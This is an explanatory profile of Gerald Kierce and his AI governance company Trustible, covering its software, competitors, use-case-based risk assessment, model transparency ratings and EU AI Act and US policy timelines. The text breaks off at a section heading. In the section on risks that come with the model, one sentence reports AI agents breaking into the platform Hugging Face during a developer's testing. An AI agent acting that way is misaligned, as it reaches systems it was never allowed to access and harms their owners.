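# Gerald Kierce on AI governance, compliance and risk management

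## Gerald Kierce, Trustible and the market for AI governance software

Gerald Kierce (also Kierce-Iturrioz) is the co-founder and chief executive of Trustible, a company in Arlington, Virginia, that sells software for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and complying with AI laws. The industry calls this work AI governance. It covers the rules, roles, reviews and records by which an organisation decides which AI systems to use and keeps them under control. Kierce's three main positions are that an organisation should judge AI risk more by how it uses a system than by the model inside, build compliance around the requirements that many laws share, and treat governance as a way to adopt AI faster.

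### Career and company

Kierce comes from Puerto Rico and has degrees in entrepreneurship and political science from the University of Dayton. A conference biography, AI Data Analytics Network's *Gerald Kierce*, lists two early employers: Meridian International Center, where Kierce worked in communications, and the Corporate Executive Board, now part of the research firm Gartner. Kierce then spent nearly a decade at FiscalNote, which sells data on laws and policy. Kierce worked there in customer success, product marketing and corporate development, served as chief of staff, and rose to run the AI Solutions division.

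Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a machine-learning engineer, worked at FiscalNote for about as long as Kierce. The two founded Trustible, with Gamino-Cheong as chief technology officer, and introduced it publicly in April 2023. Trustible (2023) used their shared history to promote the company, saying that they had spent years applying AI to policy and would now apply policy to AI.

The company announced its first funding round, of $1.6 million, on the same day. Harlem Capital led it, and the smaller investors included FiscalNote's founders, Tim Hwang and Gerald Yao. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which advised on the deal, reported the same sum and lead investor. In June 2025 Trustible (2025) announced a further $4.6 million. Lookout Ventures led that round, and the office of former Google head Eric Schmidt took part. Wilson Sonsini advised on this round too. Bedford (2025) reported in *Startup Trustible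 Raises $4.6 Million to Lead in AI Governance* that the company planned to use the money to double its Arlington staff.

Trustible does not seem to have raised more money or been sold since its 2025 funding round. In a press release of 22 July, Trustible (2026) named only institutional investors it already had in 2025. In September 2026, a vendor directory's entry on the company, *Trustible*, still listed the 2025 round as its funding.

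Kierce said in the July release that Trustible was founded because enterprises needed a platform for the people responsible for AI oversight, not "another tool built for data scientists". At the 2023 launch, Kierce had spoken of serving legal and machine-learning teams together, so the intended customer seems to have narrowed. According to the unsigned part of the July release, those responsible for oversight struggle because staff adopt AI faster than anyone can review it, risk assessments sit in Word documents and approvals in email threads, and nobody can see in one place which AI the firm is using, who owns it or whether it has been reviewed.

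### Three sets of rules

Trustible's software ties its customers' paperwork to several laws and standards, and three of them come up constantly.

The European Union adopted the EU AI Act in 2024. The law bans a few practices and sets its heaviest other duties for high-risk systems, which are those in listed categories such as hiring or credit. Some duties apply to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and others to the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, have separate duties.

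The AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out what a system is for and whom it could affect), measure (assess the risks) and manage (act on them).

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to handle AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a certified firm can still have a bad AI system.

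### What the product does

Kierce calls Trustible "TurboTax for AI governance", after the American program that asks taxpayers questions and turns the answers into a tax return. The idea is that Trustible's staff know the rules and the technology, and the customer supplies the facts. Kierce used the phrase in *Member Spotlight* (2026), a joint interview with Gamino-Cheong for the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body whose members include large US hospital systems.

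The process starts when an employee proposes a use case, meaning one use of an AI system for one purpose by one group of people. The employee fills in an intake form, and the software adds the proposal to the AI inventory, the organisation's up-to-date list of its AI systems and use cases, including AI inside bought software. A rules-based engine then compares the employee's answers with lists of known risks, scores the proposal and suggests safeguards. Low-risk proposals go through quickly, and high-risk ones go to full review. The reviewers' answers become evidence for the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 at the same time, which the customer can export for an auditor. After approval, the software sends alerts when a figure the customer tracks crosses a threshold, or when outside news, such as a reported AI incident, is relevant to the use case.

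Much of this walk-through comes from The CTO Club's *Trustible Review*, which needs to be read with some care because the site earns commissions on the software it covers and the review contradicts itself. It praises "transparent" pricing but later notes that Trustible does not publish its prices, and it reports no public API but includes one in its specification list. Its outline of the workflow does agree with Trustible's and Gamino-Cheong's descriptions.

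The TurboTax comparison describes well how the product feels to use, but it makes AI governance sound more mature than it is. Tax software applies settled rules and arithmetic, and a return is either correct or incorrect. Kierce acknowledges in the same interview that parts of the science of measuring AI risk are still developing, and gives the example of how much hallucination (confident false output) is tolerable in medicine. A guided questionnaire can make sure somebody asks that question and records an answer, but there is no established answer for it to provide.

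### The market

Kierce says more than 100 vendors compete in this market. That matches a Gartner report quoted by Holistic AI, a rival vendor. Gartner adds that few of the products meet all the needs of a large enterprise.

Shinners (2026), a sales executive at another rival, Modulos, sorts 31 of the tools into five groups: policy and compliance, observability (watching how systems behave), runtime enforcement (stopping them while they run), AI security, and enterprise platforms. Trustible is in the first group. For buyers who want the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 covered in one set of records, Shinners shortlists it with Credo AI, Saidot and Modulos itself. Monitaur is another, similar specialist. OneTrust and ServiceNow are broader vendors that sold software for other kinds of compliance and business administration before they added AI governance.

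Some newer companies make tools that monitor AI systems while they run. Nolan (2026), in *CrowdStrike and SentinelOne veterans raise $34M to tackle enterprise AI’s governance gap*, describes one of them, JetStream Security. Its product maps in real time which AI agents are running, which models and data they use, and who is behind each action, and it flags any system that departs from its purpose. JetStream raised $34 million in its first round, more than five times the total Trustible has announced from its two rounds.

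Gartner published its first ranking of AI governance platforms in June 2026. According to OneTrust, which reproduces the chart, Gartner placed thirteen vendors, with IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo as "Leaders" and OneTrust, Credo AI and Monitaur among the "Visionaries". Trustible received an "Honorable Mention", which puts it in the report but not on the chart. Two articles reproduced on the *Trustible* page of the jobs site Simplify call the company a Leader, but Trustible's own releases show that this is wrong. Trustible (2026) first announced the mention on 17 June, quoting Kierce as saying that it "validates" what customers already knew. The July version replaced "validates" with "reflects" and added "in our view" before it.

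Estimates of the market's size vary widely, even among Gartner's own forecasts. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast spending of $492 million for the year. In August, Gartner (2026) put spending on governance platforms at $275 million for the same year. Trustible's June release cites a third Gartner forecast, of growth from $65 million in 2024 to over $1.4 billion in 2030. Growth at a constant rate between those figures would put 2026 spending at about $182 million. The three forecasts may define the market differently, but Gartner does not reconcile them. In the August figures, governance platforms account for about a tenth of all spending on securing AI, less than either AI application security or tools that control how staff use AI.

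Gartner's analysts also expect mergers, and they expect the large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms. AuditBoard, which sells audit and risk software, has already bought the AI governance specialist FairNow, according to MoFo (2025), the law firm that advised it. The CyberWire reports similar deals among makers of security and monitoring tools, with Fortinet buying Virtue AI and Dynatrace agreeing to buy Arize. A customer of a small independent company like Trustible therefore takes some risk that the product will change owners, which Gartner lists as a drawback of buying from startups in general.

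Kierce does not mention any competitor by name in the CHAI interview or in the company's funding and Gartner announcements. The closest remark is the line about tools for data scientists.

### Spreadsheets and older compliance software

A company that wants to govern its AI usually already has spreadsheets, and a large one probably also has general software for governance, risk and compliance (GRC), which predates the tools made for AI. Kierce has to show why these are inadequate for governing AI.

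In the CHAI interview, Kierce's argument is mostly about volume. A hospital system may have hundreds or thousands of use cases and only a handful of people to review them, and Kierce says traditional governance processes "simply don't scale" to that point. Kierce adds that small differences between use cases can make large differences in risk. Recording a patient's conversation with a doctor carries very different risks from recording an internal call, though the same transcription tool might do both. To capture that difference, a spreadsheet would need a row for each use rather than each tool, which would soon make it very long.

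Kierce's complaint there is about processes, but others criticize GRC software directly. Lauren Kornutick, the Gartner analyst who speaks for the February forecast, thinks traditional GRC tools are not equipped for risks such as real-time automated decisions. Habayeb, the chief executive of Monitaur, argues in *Moving beyond the checklist* that vendors designed these tools for checklists and periodic IT reviews. Credo AI grants that a customer can configure a GRC tool for AI, but warns that the customer may end up changing its governance to fit the tool. It gives the example of a large networking company that started with OneTrust for AI assessments, then did the rest of the work in spreadsheets.

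The only figure on the question comes from a 2025 Gartner survey of 360 organisations, in which those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times as likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance as those without. This is weaker support than it looks, because organisations that buy such a platform probably took governance more seriously to begin with, and the comparison group includes everyone without a platform, whatever else they used.

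OneTrust concedes, against its interest as a software vendor, that home-made tools are viable for an organisation with few use cases, particularly few high-risk ones, though it says they fail as volume grows. Kierce's own argument implies that if the trouble with spreadsheets is volume, a firm with a dozen modest uses of AI has little need of Trustible. The CTO Club lists early-stage startups and lightly regulated companies as poor customers for it. The case against GRC software has also weakened since OneTrust, ServiceNow and AuditBoard built or bought features made for AI, which those products used to lack.

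Kierce recommends AI governance software and also sells it. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but it affects how much weight different claims deserve. Readers can check the argument from volume against their own organisation, so it is no weaker for coming from a vendor. Figures about Trustible's customers need outside support before they count for much, because only Trustible can see the data behind them. Agreement from Credo AI or Monitaur doesn't provide that support, since both would profit from the same conclusion. Gartner is more independent, though it sells its research to technology vendors as well as to their customers.

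### Records and running systems

The more serious objection to software like Trustible's is that it does not control what an AI system does after approval. The CTO Club notes that Trustible enforces policy "at the governance layer, not the technical layer", so it cannot stop a deployment or block a bad output while the system is running. Suppose a hospital approves a chatbot for booking appointments on condition that it gives no medical advice. The record holds the condition, the approver's name and the date of the next review, but it does not prevent the chatbot from recommending a dose to a patient. Shah (2025), in *Evaluating AI governance tools*, dismisses many products in the field as "glorified spreadsheets". Shah is head of AI product at Relyance AI, another competitor.

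Gamino-Cheong has answered this more directly than Kierce. "The governance challenge isn't about monitoring models in production," Gamino-Cheong said in both of the 2026 Gartner releases; it is about deciding which AI to deploy, under what conditions and with what oversight. Gamino-Cheong had said in the CHAI interview, three months before the first release, that governance also requires ongoing monitoring, so the later statement probably describes what Trustible chooses to sell. OneTrust makes a better argument for the same position. A monitoring tool can show that a score has changed, but someone must already have decided whether the change breaks a policy, who investigates it and what evidence to keep, and those decisions belong in a governance record. In the chatbot example, a filter could have blocked the dose only if someone had first written down that medical advice was not allowed.

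So the record is necessary but not enough on its own. In the CHAI interview, Kierce comes closest to addressing the problem by calling for users to be trained to recognise an AI system's limits and know when to override it. That is reasonable for a tool whose output a doctor reads before acting, but it helps much less when an AI agent acts on its own, faster than any reviewer can follow. Gartner now advises buyers to look for platforms that automate policy enforcement at runtime.

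Trustible may be moving in that direction. A July 2026 article on the Simplify page reports that the company has launched AI Controls, a feature with policy enforcement and monitoring of behaviour after approval. The article does not establish that the feature can stop an output. Simplify's own summary describes a more limited feature that maps one control to the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 at once, which would improve the record but would not stop the chatbot from answering.

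## Judging AI risk by how a system is used

Most of Kierce's advice rests on the claim that "risk often depends more on the use case than the model." Kierce said this in the CHAI interview, after calling it a common misconception that governance is mostly about models. The wording allows for exceptions and for some of the risk to come from the model.

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) goes further, arguing that a model's use determines which risks are relevant, and therefore what an organisation should measure, reduce and monitor. The paper's example is hallucination, which matters a great deal when a model summarises search results but perhaps not at all when it brainstorms for a short story.

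### Two recordings in one hospital

Kierce does not develop the contrast between recording an internal call and recording a patient with a doctor. The table shows how a hospital might review both uses, and all its details are illustrative.

| Step | Internal staff call | Patient's visit to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Transcribe and summarise weekly planning calls | Transcribe the visit and draft a note for the medical record |
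| Named owner | Head of internal communications | A senior physician |
| Risk class | Low | High |
| Safeguards | Tell everyone on the call; delete recordings after 30 days | Patient's consent; doctor corrects and signs each draft; vendor may not train on the recordings |
| Evidence | Completed intake form | Consent records; a test of drafts against recordings; staff training records; vendor contract |
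| Monitoring | Yearly check that the use is still the same | Monthly sample of notes, with an alert if errors pass a set limit |

If the software gets a meeting time wrong, someone can correct it by email, but if it leaves an allergy out of a medical record, the next doctor may prescribe the wrong drug. The "high" risk rating is the hospital's own and does not by itself make the tool a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

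Medical language is also harder for a model to handle. Trustible's unsigned newsletter *Understanding the Risks of AI Hallucinations in Medicine* points out that physicians' notes are full of jargon, that one drug can have several names, and that "edema" is too general to replace "leg swelling". As one remedy for hallucinations, it suggests having the system cite its sources, which here could mean linking each line of the draft to the matching moment in the recording. The assessment therefore includes the model's weaknesses, but the reviewer only knows which ones to look for after asking what the tool is for.

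The doctor's signature may lose its effect faster than any other safeguard in the table, even though it looks like the strongest. Another unsigned newsletter, Trustible's *AI models, committees, reliance, and safety*, describes a survey of 319 professionals by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which people often skipped checks on AI output, especially in routine tasks. Writing up a visit is among the most routine tasks in a hospital. The newsletter recommends training, screens that interrupt the user to prompt a check, and compulsory review steps, though it also says that people who know more about AI can become less willing to use it and find supervising it more of an effort. The hospital therefore has good reason to sample notes every month, even though a doctor has signed them all.

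### The first 90 days and Year Two

The 90-day sequence below for setting up AI governance is an illustration that draws on the advice Kierce and Gamino-Cheong gave hospitals in the CHAI interview. Kierce does not seem to have published a plan with dates, and a large organisation would probably need longer than 90 days.

The organisation spends the first 30 days finding out what AI it already uses. Staff build the AI inventory and give each entry an owner, since otherwise nobody will respond to the alerts later. Kierce also advises an organisation to define what "trust" means for it, because a hospital, an insurer and a medical device maker may define it differently. It makes sense to do this early, since the risk classes depend on the definition.

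In days 31 to 60, the organisation sorts the inventory by risk. A committee from several departments agrees on the risk classes and sends only the top class to full review. Kierce says that involving several departments helps to build shared understanding. For the serious cases, the committee should write down the expected benefit next to the risks. Kierce compares this to bioethics and adds that AI may sometimes carry less risk than the human alternative. The patient recordings, for example, should be compared with the notes that doctors now type from memory at the end of a long shift.

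Days 61 to 90 are for safeguards and evidence. Gamino-Cheong would begin by matching the risks to the organisation's existing privacy and security protections, and says this also saves time. Training also belongs in this period. Kierce observes that the first people to adopt an AI tool usually understand it well enough to supervise it, but the wider staff who adopt it later may not. The committee can then make its first approvals and set the monitoring for each.

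By the second year the records exist, and the main danger is that they go out of date. "Year Two" governance therefore needs reviews triggered by changes as well as scheduled ones. Trustible's newsletter on medical hallucinations also introduced a list of such triggers, including a new version of a model and a customer's report of a possible incident. The company estimated how often each would occur, which group would probably set it off, and whether it was likely to have a big effect on the application. It deferred the harder question of how to respond to each one.

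Risk ratings also have to change over time. If the hospital's personnel department starts using the staff-call tool to record disciplinary hearings, that is a new use case and belongs in a higher class, even though the software hasn't changed. The hospital could sample the patient tool less often after a year of clean results, but it should return to the original frequency if the model changes.

Model changes are easy to miss. Trustible's April 2025 newsletter, *How Will the Next Economic Downturn Impact AI Adoption?*, criticised OpenAI for adding powerful new image generation to GPT-4o without changing the model's name. A company that had approved ChatGPT for its staff might now face copyright risks it had never reviewed. Gamino-Cheong also complained to CHAI about how little developers disclose between versions, and concluded that organisations have to run their own assessments. Such changes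 are somewhat awkward for an approach that judges risk primarily by use. Kierce could count image generation as a new use case, but no intake form would have caught it because nobody in the company proposed it.

An organisation needs rules for handling incidents before the first one happens. In the hospital, a doctor who finds a wrong dose in a draft might report it to the tool's owner the same day. If the error has already reached a patient's record, the owner would suspend the tool and tell the patient-safety officer. After a second similar error within a month, the committee would review the use case again. The exact thresholds matter less than deciding in advance who has the authority to switch the tool off.

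### Keeping the list of risks current

Trustible's software includes lists of known risks, which the company calls taxonomies. These can draw on incidents at other organisations, so customers can learn faster than they would from their own incidents alone. Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that the company updates its assessments using new research, regulators' guidance and analysis of AI incidents, so that customers hear about problems they had not thought of.

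Much of the incident material comes from the AI Incident Database, a record of harms and near misses run by a nonprofit. In January, Trustible (2026) announced that it would sponsor the nonprofit and alert customers to new incidents involving a use case, model or vendor in their inventories. Gamino-Cheong said at the time that the company's lists of risks and safeguards "already draw heavily" on the database, and that Trustible would have no say in its editorial decisions.

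Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counted 279 incidents that the database had added since the start of that year, or about one a day by the time the study came out in October. Unfiltered alerts would be little use, so the software has to select the incidents that matter to each customer.

Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, explain how Trustible does this. Kornilova is Trustible's director of machine learning, and McGregor founded the database. They describe matching by tool or vendor name as the most obvious but least reliable method. A popular model is linked to incidents from many unrelated uses, while the incident a customer most needs to know about may involve a different model.

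Trustible compares intended uses instead. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of the system's purpose, as someone could have written it before the system went live. It writes a similar statement for each use case in the customer's inventory, leaving out details about data handling and review status. The software then converts the statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looks for pairs that are close together. For example, an incident in which a coding assistant produced unlicensed code can appear as a warning to a company that uses a different coding assistant.

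This software applies Kierce's claim, and it is encouraging that the company's engineers found they needed it to solve a practical problem. However, Kornilova and colleagues do not report how often the matches are right. They acknowledge that the language model may misdescribe a system's purpose. They also warn that the database over-represents events that drew media or academic attention, so a use case with no matching incident is not necessarily safe.

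A full public copy of Trustible's risk taxonomy is hard to find, although Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal software, lists taxonomies and model risk frameworks among the things Trustible publishes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a public comparison. It has used a language model to sort every incident in the same database by cause, type of risk, severity and EU risk level. A buyer could ask Trustible to show where its own list differs.

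### Risks that come with the model

The best outside evidence for Kierce's claim is Hoffmann's study, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Hoffmann drew on more than 200 incidents to identify six ways AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200. In three of the six, somebody intends the harm: a developer builds a harmful system, a user misuses a harmless one, or an attacker interferes with one. The other three are unintentional. The AI makes an error, its supervisors fail to catch a problem, or the system works as intended but still causes harm because of where an organisation uses it. A review of the model alone could easily miss the last two.

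Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm so far correlates "only weakly" with how capable a model is, pointing to the many incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems. This supports Kierce's view but doesn't settle the matter, because capability is only one property of a model. A basic hiring model trained on biased records can do very little, but its main risk still comes from its training. The database also favours newsworthy events and leaves out uses that went well, so nobody can use it to work out how often any kind of use ends in harm.

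Incident data also show harms that Kierce's approach cannot address. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of each year's incidents from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. A hospital's governance committee can do nothing about a fraudster who clones somebody's voice, because the fraudster does not submit an intake form. The developer, however, can make the model harder to misuse.

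Other risks exist before anyone uses the model. A developer may have trained it on copyrighted books or personal data, which is part of the reason EU law puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. AI agents have also done harm during a developer's own testing, before any customer used them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR.

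Kierce is advising organisations that adopt AI, and the claim holds up well for them. A hospital cannot retrain the model inside its transcription software, but it can decide which conversations to record and who checks the transcripts. The claim would be a poor guide for the company that built the model, or for a legislator deciding what to ask of that company.

### Trustible's model transparency ratings

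In the Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), Kierce said Trustible chose models for its own products by their performance on the task, their cost and their risk, and that the risk was often hard to understand. That experience led Trustible to compare how fully the big developers' public documents described their models. It published the results in April 2024 as model transparency ratings. In the press release, Trustible (2024) quoted Kierce calling the ratings "a lens" through which leaders could view potential risks.

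The first edition covered 21 families of large language models. Trustible took 30 criteria from the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Some had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the developer had published an acceptable use policy. Trustible graded the others as unknown, low, medium or high. "Medium" usually meant that the documents contained enough for an organisation to decide whether the model suited a given task. The overall rating depended on how many criteria earned a "yes" or at least a "medium". The raters read only the developers' own published documents, as they stood between late February and mid-March 2024.

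Most of the models fell short of the Act's transparency requirements, which had not yet taken effect. Every model with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) scored at least "medium" overall. Proprietary models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 generally did worse. Training data was the weakest area. Only two models, OLMo and Aya, had a complete public dataset and a clear account of how the developer had prepared it, and all the largest models got the lowest data rating. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's safety testing but almost nothing about its data.

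Trustible was fairly open about the limits of its ratings. It conceded that its four-level grades were somewhat subjective and that a good rating did not mean a model complied with the law. It left out image, video and audio models. Developers might also share more with customers in private. Another limit affects any model built on another model. Trustible rated Aya on what its developer, Cohere, had disclosed and did not count the disclosures for the underlying Google model, although a buyer of Aya gets both models.

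The second edition, in April 2025, covered 39 models and scored them in percentages. Trustible gave the lowest score, 25%, to xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3, and the highest, 80%, to the OLMo models. Nearly a quarter of the models scored 10% or less on data. Scores also fell from one generation of models to the next, whereas Stanford's AI Index had reported that transparency improved between 2023 and 2024. There does not seem to have been a third edition.

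### Later measures of transparency

Part of that disagreement may come from what each side counted. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of that rise to new information that companies supplied in reports for the index. Trustible looked only at developers' own publications, so it could have missed such improvements.

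The next edition of the index came closer to Trustible's view. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies a mean score of 41, down 17 points in a year. The fall somewhat overstates the change, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators, making several stricter, and had added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the mean would have been about 49. Seven of the nine companies in both editions still scored lower, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

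Training data was again among the weakest areas. However, the index is less reassuring about open models than Trustible's first edition was. Developers of open models still scored higher on average, but Wan and colleagues found they split into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The second group discloses little about how it made its models, even though anyone can download them.

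Since then, EU law has begun to require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. They devised 242 checks of whether a summary is clear and complete, and whether people such as copyright holders can use it to enforce their rights.

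AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* applies this method on a public website, which now lists 80 summaries, 16 of them not yet graded. Small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative rank highest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. The lab also lists 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, should have a summary but don't appear to. Four of them are IBM's, although IBM's 95 was the highest score in the history of the Stanford index, so how well a developer rates can evidently depend on which documents the rater asks for.

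### What a model rating can tell a hospital

None of these grades measures how safe a model is. A developer that fully documents a badly chosen dataset can outscore one that says nothing about a good dataset. A low grade means that some of a buyer's questions will have no public answer, and how much that matters depends on the use. For the patient recordings, the hospital would want to know whether the training data included medical language and the languages its patients speak, but it could manage without that information for the planning calls.

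Kierce's two positions are therefore compatible, provided the rating informs the review of a use case and does not replace it. Credo AI says the same of its own model scores, arguing that buyers should interpret benchmark results with the specific use in mind. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced that the Cloud Security Alliance would extend its risk ratings from models to AI agents and to the servers that connect models with outside tools. The extended ratings would be closer to what an organisation runs, but would still leave out the system's purpose and the people involved.

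A single overall grade is poorly suited to judging risk by use, because it is the same for every buyer. The 30 criteria behind Trustible's first ratings are more useful to the hospital than the overall label, since a reviewer can pick out the few that are relevant to recording patients. The hospital would also have to find out which model its transcription vendor uses and ask the vendor to tell it when that changes.

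## Complying with AI laws that differ and keep changing

Kierce advises companies that face several AI laws to build one programme around the requirements that recur across them, then map each new law onto the controls they already have. The most common requirements are an AI inventory, transparency towards the people affected, a named person accountable for each system, risk assessment, human oversight, and documentation. Kierce does not seem to have published a worked example of this mapping, but Trustible's software applies the same idea by using one set of answers as evidence for several laws and standards.

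To map a new law, a compliance officer would split it into single duties and look for an existing control that meets each one. Some controls will need no change, and others will need only a small one, such as a shorter deadline or an extra line in a notice. Any duty without a matching control needs a new one. The advice saves money only if few duties need new controls and the shared duties remain when the laws change.

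An alternative is to start from the strictest law. Forrester's *Why You Should Treat The EU AI Act As A Foundation* recommends this, partly because the Act's fines are large. A company that does this will seldom have to add much to comply with other laws, but it will do some work that only the EU requires.

### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a base

The NIST AI RMF covers most of the six requirements. Its govern function covers accountability, its map function produces most of what an inventory entry needs, and its measure and manage functions cover risk assessment and oversight. ISO/IEC 42001 adds routines to sustain this work, such as internal audits, management reviews and a process for correcting faults. A company could reasonably use the NIST framework to decide what to examine and the ISO standard to make sure somebody examines it every year.

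Trustible's software supports both, but Kierce does not seem to have said publicly which one a company should adopt first, or how much either would help it comply with a law.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the same presumption, so a regulator could accept that a certified company has good routines and still ask it to show that it meets the Act's other requirements.

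Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, would have given a legal defence to some companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The state replaced the act in 2026 before it took effect, and the new law dropped the defence, as the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) points out. A company that adopted the NIST framework because of the first act still has a working programme, but it never got the legal benefit.

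### What the EU AI Act asks of a company

A company's duties under the AI Act depend on its role and on what the system is for. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in logging and a means of human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The deployer, which has fewer duties, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

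A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways: selling a bought system under its own name, substantially modifying it, or using it for a high-risk purpose. A personnel department that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants may well have put it to a high-risk use. An inventory organised by use case would show this new use.

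The rules on general-purpose AI models affect most companies only indirectly. The developer of such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A bank that only uses a product built on such a model does not have these duties.

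Forrester puts fines under the EU AI Act at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and up to €35 million or 7% for using AI in a way the Act bans.

### The timetable after the 2026 delay

The table gives the main dates, which come from the European Parliament's guide and the Commission.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
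| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
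| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The two high-risk dates are new. The listed uses were due to come under the rules in August 2026 and the regulated products a year later, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both deadlines. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

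The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied to almost every company using AI. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding. Training records made for the old rule should still be good evidence of compliance with the new one.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time. But the limited changes are fairly good news for anyone who has already mapped their controls to the Act, because most of the duties they planned for are still there.

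### The cost of starting late

In March 2024, Kierce told the Responsible AI Institute that "organizations that delay implementation will risk increased costs to retrofit compliance." The EU later postponed its rules for listed uses by 16 months, which gave companies that had ignored the warning more time. Some companies that acted on it prepared for the original August 2026 deadline without the standards meant to guide compliance, and may have to redo part of the work. In Colorado, a company that started early could have spent money on yearly impact assessments that state law no longer requires.

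The Act gives companies another reason to wait, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. AI products change so often that many may not keep this exemption for long.

However, the delay does not make compliance cheaper. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. For 20 such systems, a company would pay roughly €480,000 to €810,000, whether in 2026 or 2027. A company that buys more AI during the delay without recording it will also have more to find and assess later. Kierce gave no figures for the cost of retrofitting, and a fair comparison would have to include what early starters wasted.

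The warning therefore applies only to some compliance work. An inventory, named owners and regular record-keeping are useful under any version of these laws, and they get harder to set up as a company adds systems. Technical files and assessments written to one law's template can wait until that law is settled. Kierce did not distinguish between these two kinds of work in his 2024 remark, although the advice to build around shared requirements implies that a company should.

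### Federal policy from Biden to Trump

In the same interview, Kierce said he expected new laws around the world to make AI governance "inevitable". US federal policy has mostly moved in the other direction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government and told federal agencies, including NIST, to write guidance. It placed few direct duties on companies that only used AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Kierce does not seem to have commented publicly on the order or its revocation.

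In an unsigned newsletter of February 2025, Trustible described the repeal as part of a wider turn by governments from AI safety to AI opportunity. It cited Vice President Vance's speech at a summit in Paris, Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute, and French, German and Italian unease about the EU AI Act. It called expected layoffs at the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, "the final nail in the coffin" for safety priorities in the executive branch. But Trustible said the situation was "not doomsday", because many companies had their own reasons to show that they developed AI responsibly.

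The prediction about Europe has held up well, since the EU postponed its high-risk rules 17 months later. The prediction about NIST was too pessimistic, since the government kept NIST's AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Politics can still affect the NIST framework, however. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The functions a company would build on do not depend on those passages, but anyone using the framework as a permanent base should record which version they used.

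### The federal effort to override state laws

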